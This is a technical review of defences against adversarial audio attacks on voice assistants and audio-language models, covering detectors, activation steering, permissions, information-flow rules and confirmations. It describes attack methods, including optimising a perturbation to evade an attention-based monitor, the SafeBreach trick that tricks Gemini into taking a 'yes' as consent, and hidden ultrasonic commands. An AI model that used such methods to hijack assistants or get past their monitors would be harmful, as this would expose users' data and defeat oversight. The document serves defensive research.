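The check missed almost all attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it could not hear the recording. Such replies look normal. For example, an assistant should say that it can't hear anything if a file is empty or damaged, and verifying that claim requires the recording. The check did better when the response was openly malicious. Emailing the user's appointments clearly doesn't fit a request for a summary, so the check may catch the attack in the meeting example more often than it catches attacks on average.

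An intent-independent signal must produce the same behaviour after every request, so the attacker can't tailor the answer to what the user asked. A false claim that the model can't hear the audio avoids this problem because it is a plausible reply to almost any question about a recording, whereas sending an unrequested email is not.

A model that the audio has already steered is a poor judge if it processes the same audio again. Asking whether an answer fits the request is another request, and AudioHijack is designed to override requests. The model might write the attacker's opening words instead of "yes" or "no". A developer could treat any such reply as an alarm, but an attacker who knew about the check could train the signal to make the model answer "no" to the security question.

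If the judge does not receive the audio, the perturbation cannot influence it directly, but the judge also cannot check the response against what was said. The template that Chen and colleagues published contains only the instruction and the response, so their low detection rate does not prove that the perturbation misled the judge. Missing information could explain much of it. Voxtral-Mini is also small, at 3 billion parameters, and a larger model might judge better.

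A developer could instead give a separate language model the request, the answer and a transcript from an independent speech recogniser. If the transcript contains an hour of clear conversation, an answer claiming that the recording is inaudible becomes suspicious. This would address the worst gap in the self-check, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

### Hiding part of the audio

Hiding part of the audio, like distorting it, should disrupt an adversarial perturbation more than ordinary speech, because a model can usually follow a sentence with a missing syllable. Chen and colleagues used this difference to build a detector, adapting UniGuardian, a defence for text models.

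The detector runs the model once on the full recording and once with some of the audio tokens masked. It compares the next-token probabilities $p$ and $q$ from the two runs using the same symmetric divergence as the adapted version of WaveGuard, $D = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln(p_i/q_i)$.

The area under the curve was 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how much audio was hidden, and the equal error rate was 0.21 to 0.36. Even at the lower rate, the defence would flag about one in five harmless recordings, which is too many for a voice assistant in daily use.

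Hiding fewer tokens worked better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's excessive confidence on adversarial audio, which reduces the effect of masking. Suppose only two tokens are possible. A hijacked model gives the attacker's first word a probability of 0.999, which masking lowers to 0.99, a divergence of about 0.02. A model summarising an ordinary meeting gives its first word a probability of 0.6, which masking lowers to 0.5, a divergence of about 0.04. The harmless recording therefore gets the higher score. Hiding a large share of the audio probably makes the problem worse, because it removes words the model needs for a normal answer.

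### Measuring the shift in attention

AudioHijack shifts the model's attention from the user's request to the altered audio. Chen and colleagues found that this shift is a more reliable sign of the attack than the output probabilities.

Each of the model's layers has several attention heads, and every head distributes its own total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. For head $h$ in layer $l$, let $W_{\text{audio}}^{l,h}$ be the weight that falls on the audio, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and let $W_{\text{context}}^{l,h}$ be the same average for the user's request. The detector calculates the difference for every head:

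$$D^{l,h} = W_{\text{audio}}^{l,h} - W_{\text{context}}^{l,h}$$

Suppose that during a normal answer one attention head places 0.20 of its weight on the audio and 0.50 on the request, with the rest on other tokens. The audio weight minus the request weight is −0.30. If a hijack changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, the difference becomes +0.10.

A single head would be unreliable, because a legitimate request for a word-for-word transcript also directs attention to the audio. The detector therefore collects the differences from all heads into one long list. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses this list into a few numbers $z$ by keeping the directions in which the recordings vary most. A linear classifier then raises an alarm if

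$$w \cdot z + b > 0$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ define a flat boundary between harmless and hijacked examples. Chen and colleagues used a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

This detector reached a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.93, much better than the other three defences. When the audio was unaltered, Voxtral-Mini gave clearly more attention to the user's request than to the recording, so a shift towards the audio is easy to notice.

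If half of the test examples were attacks, the two figures imply that the detector flagged about 1.9% of the harmless ones. If one recording in a thousand were altered, that rate would produce about 20 false alarms for each attack caught. Normal use may also include more requests for full transcripts than the test did, and those requests are the most likely to resemble an attack in the attention weights.

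### Evading the attention detector

An attacker who knows about the detector can make the attack harder to detect by lowering the model's attention to the altered audio. In the original search, the attention term raised the average attention weight on that audio to at least 0.015, or 1.5% of the total. When Chen and colleagues lowered this minimum to 0.010, the attack success rate fell by at most 0.10, while the detector's recall fell from 0.93 to 0.69 and its precision from 0.98 to 0.90.

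Drawing more attention to the audio helps the signal override the user's request but also makes it easier to detect. In this test, the attacker gained more from avoiding detection than it lost in effectiveness. The detector missed 7% of the original attacks and 31% of the attacks that drew less attention. If these attacks succeed 90% and 80% of the time respectively, and the detector misses successful and failed attempts equally often, the share of attempts that both succeed and escape detection rises from 6% (0.90 × 0.07) to 25% (0.80 × 0.31).

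The fall in precision suggests that the detector also changed between the two tests. An attacker cannot affect harmless recordings, so a fixed classifier should flag as many of them as before, and the lower recall alone would reduce precision only to about 0.97. If the mix of examples stayed the same, a precision of 0.90 implies roughly four times as many false alarms. Chen and colleagues may have trained a new classifier on the quieter attacks. If so, a developer who kept the old one could miss even more of those attacks.

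This attacker adjusted only one setting. A more determined one could add the classifier's score to the loss, just as an attacker could with a guard model's estimate:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \hat{C}}\big[\,L(M(x', c),\, r) + \lambda \max(w \cdot z(x', c) + b,\, 0)\,\big]$$

The added term is zero unless the detector would raise an alarm. The attention weights and the linear classifier's score both change smoothly with the input, so the attacker can compute how to adjust the waveform to lower the score. How much harder evading the detector makes the attack depends on how much a hijack needs the unusual attention pattern. Attention to the audio rose even in searches without the attention term, which suggests that a hijack needs at least some of this pattern. But the attacker may be able to spread the shift in attention across the heads in a way the classifier does not detect.

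### Who can read the model's internals

Only the operator of a model can read its attention weights. A developer who runs a published model can build the detector, but an attacker can download the same model, build a similar detector and practise against it. The provider of a closed model can keep both the parameters and the detector private. Customers who use that model through an API receive only its answers, perhaps with a few token probabilities, so they depend on the provider to monitor its attention. They can still write a warning prompt or run a self-check, but those two defences performed worst.

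The detector also needs part of the answer to reach a decision, because it measures attention from the tokens the model writes. It can still stop an email from being sent if the application holds back every tool call until the check is complete. A voice assistant that speaks while generating its answer may already have read out a false statement or a malicious address by then.

### Steering the model towards refusal

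A developer who can read a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on as it processes an input, can also change them. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the activations to make a certain type of answer more likely. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to make audio-language models refuse harmful spoken questions.

Defensive prompts can cause excessive refusals. Researchers who wanted to avoid this measured it with pairs of similar questions, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. A defensive prompt originally written for image models raised the share of harmful questions that Qwen2-Audio refused from 62% to 90%, but it also raised the share of harmless questions refused from 22% to 64%. On a general audio benchmark, the same prompt caused refusals in under 3% of cases, so a developer who tested only ordinary requests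 would have missed the problem.

SARSteer first finds a direction that corresponds to refusal. The model processes 100 harmful spoken questions twice, once with the usual written instruction and once with the sentence "I cannot assist with that" added to it. If $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{refusal}}$ are the average activations of a layer in the two cases, the steering vector is

$$v = \mu_{\text{refusal}} - \mu$$

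Adding $v$ directly would also make the model refuse more harmless questions. Lin and colleagues therefore apply PCA to the activations from 100 harmless questions and take the ten main directions in which they vary. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $U$, they remove the part of $v$ that lies along them and add a tenth of the remainder to the layer's activations $h$ for each token that the model writes:

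$$v_\perp = (I - UU^\top)\,v, \qquad h' = h + 0.1\,v_\perp$$

In a simplified case with two numbers per layer, suppose $v = (3, 4)$ and the harmless questions vary only in the first number. Then $v_\perp = (0, 4)$, and steering adds $(0, 0.4)$.

Vectors taken from the difference between harmful and harmless speech made Qwen2-Audio less safe, raising the share of harmful questions it answered from 52% to 84%. A vector based on the difference between spoken questions that the model refused and those it answered raised the share to 91%. Lin and colleagues explain that harmful and harmless speech lie too far apart inside the model for such a difference to be a useful direction. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the activations for harmful and harmless questions scored 0.67 when the questions were written and 0.06 when they were spoken. A simpler explanation for the rise to 84% may be that moving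 a harmful question towards the harmless ones leads the model to treat it as harmless and answer it, but this would not explain the rise to 91%.

The table gives SARSteer's results on 250 pairs of spoken questions. The balanced refusal rate averages the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless questions not refused, so higher is better.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SARSteer | Balanced refusal rate, no defence | Balanced refusal rate, SARSteer |
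|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 10.8% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 10.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8% | 0.0% | 57.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% | 31.2% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 5.2% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0% | 30.0% | 71.4% | 69.2% |

A vector and settings that suit one model may not suit another. SARSteer works very well on Qwen2-Audio but has little effect on Voxtral-Mini. A defensive prompt lowered attack success on Voxtral-Mini to 2.4%, but the model then refused 54% of the harmless questions, compared with 0.8% under SARSteer.

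Lin and colleagues also checked their automatic judge against human ratings of 500 answers. The two agreed on 91%, and in 43 of the 46 disagreements the judge labelled a safe answer unsafe. The true attack success rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than reported, with and without steering.

### Steering under perturbation

Lin and colleagues then altered the recordings. Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 24.4% of the questions when the recordings had an optimised perturbation and to 27.2% when they had random noise. SARSteer reduced these rates to 6.0% and 7.2%.

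This is a weak test of adversarial audio. The optimised perturbation was less successful than random noise, and both produced fewer harmful answers than the unaltered recordings. Lin and colleagues suggest that the changes made the speech harder to understand. They do not say whether the search for the perturbation took the steering into account. A white-box attacker could easily account for the steering, because SARSteer only adds a known vector to each layer.

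They also converted two attacks on text models into speech and tried 50 examples of each on Kimi-Audio. The first attack rephrases a harmful request, for instance as role play or academic research. It succeeded in 58% of cases without a defence and 10% with SARSteer. The second adds an optimised string of characters to the request. Reading the string aloud distorts it, so this attack succeeded in only 14% of cases without a defence and 6% with SARSteer. SARSteer therefore seems useful against requests whose wording disguises their purpose.

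SARSteer is unlikely to protect against the attack in the meeting recording, because neither the request for a summary nor the instruction to email appointments resembles a harmful question. Some of AudioHijack's signals are also designed to make the model refuse an ordinary request, and steering the model towards refusal would not counter those.

Steering a model against injection would require a direction that makes it follow the user's request and treat the recording only as material. Feng and colleagues' ARGUS method trains a classifier and uses the weights of its boundary as the steering vector. A developer could try the same with examples of hijacked and normal answers. The attention detector suggests that the two differ consistently, but a difference that helps detect an attack may not help reverse it.

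### Replacing the activations that a perturbation disturbs

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, try to repair the model's processing instead of pushing it towards refusal. They assume that a perturbation works mainly through a small share of the model's neurons, the individual units that produce its activations. For each neuron $i$, they measure how much its activation $A_i$ changes on average over the $N$ positions of the input:

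$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big|A_i(x'_n) - A_i(x_n)\big|$$

One study selects the 0.1% to 20% of neurons whose activations change most and compares three ways of treating them. Patching replaces their activations with those from the clean recording, pruning sets them to zero, and bias addition adds 1 to each.

The attack was much stronger than the perturbation in the SARSteer tests, although the two were tested on different questions. It made Qwen2-Audio comply with 79% of harmful spoken questions and Llama-Omni with 92%. Both models had refused all the unaltered questions, and they still refused them all when random noise was added.

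Patching in the language model gave the best balance of protection and usefulness. Djanibekov and colleagues report that their defences prevented up to 99% of the attacks on Qwen2-Audio. The table shows how the defences affected ordinary use, measured by word error rate on clear speech and answer quality on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Defence | Word error rate | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.77 |
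| Noise reduction alone | 3.4% | 6.28 |
| Weakest added noise | 7.3% | 5.96 |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 2.9% | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 3.2% | 6.80 |
| Bias on 0.1% of encoder neurons | 85.9% | 5.97 |

A high defence rate can mislead, as the last row shows. Bias addition in the encoder also stopped many attacks, but it left the model unable to transcribe most words. Djanibekov and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the answer contained no sign of compliance, so a meaningless answer counted as a stopped attack.

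The protection and usefulness figures for patching come from different set-ups. To measure protection, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement activations from the original recording, before the attacker altered it. A real defender doesn't have that recording. To measure usefulness, they took the activations from a copy cleaned by a noise-reduction program, as a real system would have to. They did not report how many attacks patching stops when the activations come from a cleaned copy.

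Noise reduction alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, so patching could add almost no protection. Patching does avoid most of the loss in answer quality, because the model keeps its original activations in the neurons that the perturbation disturbs least. However, it triples the computation needed to run the model, not counting noise reduction.

Djanibekov and colleagues tested their defences against an attacker who had full access to the model but computed perturbations for the undefended version. They argue from this access that the defences hold up against a highly capable attacker. An adaptive attacker, however, would include the noise reduction and patching in the search for perturbations.

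AudioHijack may work against patching without modification. Patching relies on a cleaned copy of the recording in which the perturbation is gone, but an artificial echo at the same frequencies as the carrier may remain after noise reduction. Patching would then replace the altered recording's activations with almost identical ones, and the hijack would continue. Whether this happens depends on how much of the echo the noise-reduction program removes. Djanibekov and colleagues had no reason to measure this because they studied jailbreaks built from added noise.

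### Training on adversarial audio

Adversarial training changes the model's parameters so that perturbations have less effect in the first place. During training, an attacker's search looks for a harmful perturbation of each example, and the developer then adjusts the model to give the right answer anyway. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y$ for the right answer, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p < \varepsilon} L\big(M_\theta(x+\delta, c),\, y\big)\Big]$$

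In adversarial training, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation that makes the right answer least likely, and the outer minimisation changes the model's parameters to make that answer likely again despite the perturbation. Old perturbations stop working as the model changes, so training has to keep finding new ones.

Feng and colleagues report that Alexos and colleagues (2025) trained a model in this way on artificial pairs of harmful speech and text, and that it became safer than it did with standard safety training. The model combined a speech encoder with the language model Flan-T5. This result covers only jailbreaks on one model design, and Feng and colleagues did not test any training-based defences in their own comparison.

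Adversarial training against injection needs a different target output $y$ from training against jailbreaks, where $y$ is a refusal. For the meeting recording, $y$ should be the summary the model would give if nobody had altered the music. The training examples therefore have to combine many recordings with many requests, and the search has to find perturbations that work across those requests. Training only on refusals could teach the model to refuse whenever a recording sounds unusual, which would help an attacker who wants to disable the assistant.

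Adversarial training requires considerable computation. AudioHijack uses 2,000 search steps for most models and 3,000 for those with discrete tokens. Attacking 10,000 training examples once at that strength would take at least 20 million steps, so a developer would have to use much shorter, weaker searches. The model may then resist those attacks but not an attacker who searches for longer. Training on added noise also doesn't guarantee resistance to an artificial echo, so the search would have to include echoes.

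Some methods make data collection easier by avoiding new recordings. Feng and colleagues describe SEA, which generates artificial versions of the internal features that malicious inputs would produce and trains the model on those. However, the protection depends on how closely the artificial features match those of real attacks.

Training with too little data can be useless or harmful. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio with RRS, a method that reshapes the model's internal representations to balance safety against excessive refusals. They used 100 examples, whereas the developers of RRS had used 2,100. The attack success rate on their paired questions was 52.4%, almost unchanged from 51.6% without training, and on another set of harmful questions it rose from 27.5% to 38.4%. This is weak evidence about how RRS performs with its full training data, but developers with only a small collection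 of attacks should measure safety again after training and before release.

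## Limits on what a deceived assistant can do

An application can limit the damage from a hijacked model because the model only writes tool calls, and ordinary code decides whether to run them. In its reply to AudioHijack, Microsoft left this protection to developers and, according to Futurism, said it offers them "tools and guidance".

Developers of text agents have also moved towards limiting what a deceived model can do. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that injected text reaches an agent through the same channel as its instructions, so a warning in the prompt makes an attack harder but doesn't remove the weakness. A check on each proposed tool call before it runs can still work after the model has been deceived.

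### Giving each task only the tools it needs

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task requires. If the application withholds calendar and email access while the assistant summarises a meeting, a hijacked model can still write a call to send the appointments to someone else, but the application cannot execute it.

The application first has to work out which tools a request needs. AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material a text agent reads, includes a tool filter that does this. A language model reads the user's task and picks the tools before the agent starts, and so before it reads anything an attacker wrote. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares this filter with other defences, using GPT-4o.

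| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier for injected instructions | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The filter stopped slightly more attacks than the classifier, with no measurable loss of usefulness. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a DeepSeek model on AgentDojo's banking tasks. There the filter lowered attack success from 4.3% to 0%, but task completion fell from 86.6% to 25.0%, possibly because the filter withheld tools that the tasks needed. A developer should therefore measure the filter's effect on ordinary requests before relying on it.

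A tool filter also cannot help when the user's request needs the tool that the attacker wants. If the user asks the assistant to email the summary to a colleague, the email tool has to be available, and the attacker can try to change the recipient. A vague request such as "deal with whatever came up in this meeting" is much riskier than a specific one such as "summarise this meeting". In *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash in banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the assistant, 13.9% when the user specified the task fully, and 23.2% for tasks in between.

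AgentDojo's attacks are text. The filter can work against adversarial audio only if the model that picks the tools doesn't process the recording, because AudioHijack could control its choice of tools just as it controls an answer. If the user types the request, the application can send only that text to the filter.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a test from which developers can learn more about audio attacks. The test inserts the attacker's tool call into the agent's run after its first legitimate call, rather than trying to deceive the model. This simulates a model under the attacker's full control, so it makes no difference whether text or sound produced the call. In a separate test, the paper's permission checks reduced usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use.

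Even this test can undercount attacks. With no defence in place, some inserted calls ran but were not counted as successes, for example because the agent had not yet fetched the data the attacker wanted. Such details matter when the reported attack success rate under a defence is near zero. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* audited one benchmark of tool-using agents and found four kinds of defect, all unnoticed until then because the resulting figures looked reasonable.

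### Keeping the recording apart from the request

An application that bases permissions on the user's request must know which part of the input is the request. This is easy if the user types the request and uploads the recording as a file. It is harder in a call with several participants, or when an agent fetches recordings by itself. It is also harder in a live conversation, because the same microphone picks up the user's voice and the sound of the room.

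Labelling the two parts does little if one model processes both and treats them alike. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one inside an image, and the models followed the text 2 to 300 times as often. Their defence uses this difference by turning all untrusted text into images before the model reads it, while keeping the user's request as text.

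In tests with documents, converting untrusted text to images lowered attack success from 75% to 0% on GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 98.2% to 55.4% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded 17.8% of the time on GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 100% when the model received the documents as text. Zhang and colleagues also converted untrusted text to speech and report that this worked about as well as images.

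The audio in the speech version is not adversarial, because the defender produces the recording from text and the attacker controls the words but does not alter the waveform. Zhang and colleagues state that their defence does not protect against attacks made in the image itself, and the altered meeting recording is the audio equivalent of such an attack. Voice assistants may also distinguish less between text and speech, because developers train them to follow spoken requests. Zhang and colleagues found that training a model on harmless instructions in images weakened the protection.

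A stricter design uses two models. The first can use tools, but it reads only the user's request and writes a plan from it. The second processes the recording, has no tools and returns its answer as data. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this division to text agents.

The plan for the meeting recording is to give it to the listening model, then show the model's answer to the user. AudioHijack can still make the listening model write an order to list the user's appointments and email them. The application displays that order where the summary should be, and no code acts on it. The appointments stay private, but the user does not get a summary.

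### Rules on what data may do

The two-model design leaves open how a plan may use the listening model's answer. If the user says "email the summary to whoever chaired the meeting", the recipient has to come from the recording, which the attacker may have altered.

Information-flow control deals with this by giving every value a trust level and tracking it through the plan. In a simple version, values from the user have level 1 and values from outside have level 0. A value computed from several others gets the lowest level among them:

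$$\ell\big(f(v_1,\dots,v_n)\big) = \min_i \ell(v_i)$$

The application can then require level 1 for an email's recipient but accept level 0 for its text. It sends the summary to an address that the user typed, but not to one from the recording. The rule also blocks the real chair's address when it comes from an unaltered recording, because the trust level depends on where a value came from, not on whether it is correct.

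Such rules can be very secure but also very restrictive. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that writes its plan before reading untrusted data. With information-flow control, no attack succeeded in 949 runs, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 7 of 21 tasks involving the messaging service Slack under comparable rules. Another system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of these tasks without the rules and 8 with them.

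SPA had much of its security even without the rules. In that case, only four attacks succeeded, all against the same banking task. *The LLMbda Calculus* says this task requires the agent to read an untrusted file and act on its contents. The rules blocked those four attacks, but they also stopped the system from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. A developer might therefore apply strict rules only to payments, messages to new recipients and other actions that are hard to undo.

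These results also come from AgentDojo and are not direct evidence about audio. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise concerns instructions planted in the data that Gemini's tools fetch, such as emails. The rules should also work for recordings if the application sets the trust level by source, because an uploaded file then has level 0 whatever it sounds like.

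The rules fail if a false command enters through the trusted source. The compromised recogniser that Krčo and colleagues built adds a bank transfer to the user's own message, so the transfer would have level 1 and the rules would protect it as if the user had asked for it.

A rule that limits which web addresses an assistant can open must also check where each request ends up. The Gemini voice assistant refused to open addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service did not list as safe. In SafeBreach's report *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), researchers simulated a redirect from an approved domain to the Zoom app. Gemini followed it without asking the user, and the phone joined a meeting and streamed the victim's video.

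### Asking the user first

If permissions and flow rules are not enough to determine whether an action is legitimate, the application can ask the user. AudioHijack's tests offer some support for asking. The attack that makes the assistant list appointments and email them succeeded least often on Voxtral-Mini, the model that often asked before sending anything.

Voxtral-Mini's answer contained the attacker's chosen words in 89% of trials, but the model completed the tool calls in only 63%, and further errors reduced the rate to 59%. Asking the user therefore seems to have stopped many emails from being sent after the attacker had hijacked the answer.

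No user answered those questions, so the test does not show how many people would have approved the email. Someone who asked for a summary would probably refuse to send their appointments to a stranger if the question named the action and the address. The questions also came from the model, not from a rule in the application, so an attacker could look for a signal that makes the model write that the user has already agreed.

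SafeBreach's attack shows how a required confirmation can fail. The attacker sends the victim a message through an app such as WhatsApp. When the victim asks Gemini to read out the phone's notifications, Gemini processes the instructions in the message. The researchers first tried to make Gemini open a smart window the next time the user said "yes", but it refused every time. It complied if it had first asked whether to open the window. They inferred that Google's safeguard checked whether the user's reply made sense as an answer to Gemini's last output.

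SafeBreach then made Gemini ask about the window in Chinese and immediately add, in English, "Is that all you needed me to do?" A user who knows no Chinese answers the English question, and the system treats the "yes" as permission to open the window. In another version, the question about the window appeared on the screen as link text, which Gemini does not read aloud, so the user heard only a question asking if they were still there.

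The same trick made Gemini store a false name in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task that reads the user's recent messages. SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that an improved content classifier blocked the attacks. The attack was delivered as text but exploited a spoken confirmation. A model hijacked through sound could in principle output the same pair of questions.

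A safer confirmation would come from the application, which has access to the contents of the tool call. It could show the exact recipient and content in the user's language and require a tap on the screen, which a recording cannot produce. Drivers and smart speaker users may have no screen to tap, so the application could delay the action until they can review it. It should also ask only about consequential actions, because people who approve dozens of harmless ones a day may stop reading the question.

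### Checking who is speaking

Using speaker verification, which compares a voice with a known sample, to authorise commands would not stop the attack in the meeting recording, because the real user submits the file and asks for the summary. Checking the recording itself would not help either, since the perturbation is in the music and has no voice to check, and a meeting contains several voices that are not the user's.

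Checking voices is more useful against someone who plays a command near the device while the user is talking. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested this situation on eleven audio-capable models with more than 50 simulated tools. They overlaid the user's speech with a second spoken command, disguised in ten ways, including ultrasound, distortion, whispering and foreign languages. An attack succeeded if the model followed the second command instead of the user's. Another language model judged this from the answers and tool calls.

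The average attack success rate was 49%, ranging from 27% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% on Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's lower rate does not necessarily mean it is safer, because it carried out only 42% of users' commands even without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Across all models, the attacks also reduced the share of user commands carried out correctly from 76% to 25%.

Liu and colleagues then built a defence that needs no stored sample of the user's voice. It separates the sound into two tracks and turns each voice into a list of numbers, $e_1$ and $e_2$, that describes the speaker. It compares the lists by their cosine similarity:

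$$S = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert\, \lVert e_2 \rVert}$$

$S$ is close to 1 if the two voices are alike. The defence blocks the input if the second track is loud enough to matter, $S$ is below a threshold, and a transcript of the second track contains a meaningful command. The threshold depends on how loud the second track is relative to the first, because quiet speech gives a less reliable description of the speaker.

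| How the attacker disguised the command | Attack success without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| High frequencies | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Short pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Ultrasonic carrier | 81.6% | 34.0% |

Over all ten disguises, the average success rate fell to about 14%. But the defence works badly where several people talk. Of 200 harmless commands, it wrongly flagged none with the noise of a public station, 28 with cafeteria noise, and 70 (35%) with the noise of a small meeting room. Liu and colleagues suggest asking the user for confirmation in such cases, which brings back the problems of confirmation. They also acknowledge that the method is less reliable if the attacker replays or clones the user's own voice.

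One study tested some of its attacks on a commercial phone with the Doubao assistant. Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory spoke to the assistant while an ultrasonic loudspeaker played hidden commands, and the phone carried out about 60% of them. In one case, it sent the user's live location to the attacker by text message. The study is small, but it goes beyond AudioHijack's experiments by including a finished product and people speaking during the attack.

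Liu and colleagues used disguised spoken commands rather than optimised perturbations in a harmless recording. Their defence looks for intelligible speech from a second voice, so it would probably detect nothing in AudioHijack's altered music. They also did not test permissions or information-flow rules.

Other evaluations of voice agents cover requests that people speak to the agent themselves. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) has more than 6,000 synthetic spoken queries, and its safety part tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests from the user. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) simulates phone calls in which the caller speaks the attack, and explicitly distinguishes this from AudioHijack. The agents it tested were good at refusing. A good refusal score in either benchmark is little evidence of how an agent would handle an attack that the user neither makes nor hears.

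### Harm that needs no tool, and what to record

A model without tools can still give a false answer, refuse a harmless request or display a malicious link, and permissions don't prevent any of these. SafeBreach made Gemini announce invented messages from the victim's real contacts, such as a manager asking for documents. The attacker didn't need to know a contact's name, because they instructed Gemini to use one from the notifications. A driver who hears such a message from their own assistant has little reason to doubt it, and may carry out the harmful action themselves.

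A summary of a spoken meeting rarely needs links, so the application can reduce the risk from them by removing web addresses from the listening model's answer or displaying them as plain text. False statements and unjustified refusals are harder to filter out, though an independent transcript would let the user check the summary against what people said.

Logs can help a developer find the cause of an attack and undo its effects, though they do not prevent it. A tool call does not show what led to it, so a useful log would also contain the original sound, the transcript, the user's request, the model's full answer and the source of each value in the call. The sound is essential if the recogniser is compromised.

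SafeBreach's advice to track every channel between assistant and user also applies to logging confirmations. The log should record what the user heard and what appeared on the screen, since a text log of the conversation would show a question about the window followed by "yes". It should also cover changes to memory and scheduled tasks, which can continue to cause harm after the conversation ends. Keeping the original sound reduces privacy, particularly for meetings, where the recording includes people who never used the assistant. A developer could limit this by keeping the sound only for sessions that led to a consequential action, but would then have no recording to examine when the harm was a false summary.

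## Combining the layers and testing them together

No single defence that researchers have tested against AudioHijack stops it reliably, so a developer might run several detectors and act if any of them raises an alarm. The strength of this combination depends largely on how often the detectors miss the same attacks.

### When misses multiply

Suppose five detectors each miss half of all attacks and wrongly flag 4% of harmless recordings. If their misses are independent, all five miss an attack only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the same attacks fool all five, the combination still misses half. False alarms also add up, with at least one detector flagging 18% of harmless recordings if the false alarms are independent and 20% if they never coincide.

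For two detectors with miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and false positive rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, the limits are

$$\max(0,\; m_1+m_2-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both miss}) \;\le\; \min(m_1,\, m_2)$$

$$\max(f_1,\, f_2) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one false alarm}) \;\le\; \min(1,\; f_1+f_2)$$

The joint miss rate reaches its upper limit when the detectors' misses overlap fully, so the combination misses as many attacks as the better detector alone. It reaches its lower limit when the misses overlap as little as possible. Independent detectors fall in between, with a joint miss rate of $m_1 m_2$ and a false alarm rate of $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$.

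Among the countermeasures that Chen and colleagues tried, the self-check caught 28% of attacks and the attention detector caught 93%, though this fell to 69% when the attacker adapted to the detector.

| Share of attacks missed | Original attack | Attack adapted to the attention detector |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check alone | 72% | 72% |
| Attention detector alone | 7% | 31% |
| Both, if they cover each other's gaps | 0% | 3% |
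| Both, if misses are independent | 5% | 22% |
| Both, if misses overlap fully | 7% | 31% |

These figures for the pair are only illustrative, because Chen and colleagues did not measure the two detectors together. The 28% catch rate for the self-check on adapted attacks is an assumption, not a result they reported.

Even if the self-check and the attention detector miss attacks independently, adding the self-check helps little. It helps even less against attacks that cause false refusals, which it almost always misses. Against an attacker who only wants to disable the assistant, the joint miss rate therefore stays close to the attention detector's own rate of 7% or 31%.

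Misses can also overlap because some kinds of attack are harder for both detectors to catch. Suppose half of the adapted attacks cause refusals, which the self-check always misses, and half cause malicious actions, of which it misses 44%. Its average miss rate is then 72%, as before. If the attention detector misses 50% of the refusals and 12% of the malicious actions, its average is still 31%. Even if the detectors' misses are independent within each kind of attack, both miss 28% of all attacks, compared with the 22% found by multiplying their average miss rates.

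Even if two detectors' misses are independent on one set of attacks, they may not be on another. An attacker who knows both detectors will search for signals that get past both, so a joint miss rate measured on older attacks may be far too low.

### Rare attacks and frequent alarms

Most recordings that people give to an assistant are harmless. If a share $\pi$ of all recordings is hostile, a detector with false positive rate $f$ produces

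$$\frac{f\,(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

false alarms for every attack that arrives. With the self-check's false positive rate of 4% and one hostile recording in 10,000, that is about 400. The self-check would catch only 28% of the attacks, so there would be more than 1,400 false alarms for each one it caught.

At its estimated false positive rate of 1.9%, the attention detector would raise roughly 200 false alarms per attack caught. If the two detectors' misses are independent of each other, and so are their false alarms, raising an alarm when either detector does would increase this to about 610, but would catch about 95% of the original attacks instead of 93%.

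A developer can instead require both detectors to agree. Under the same assumptions, this reduces the false alarms to about 29 per attack caught, but the pair catches only 26% of attacks.

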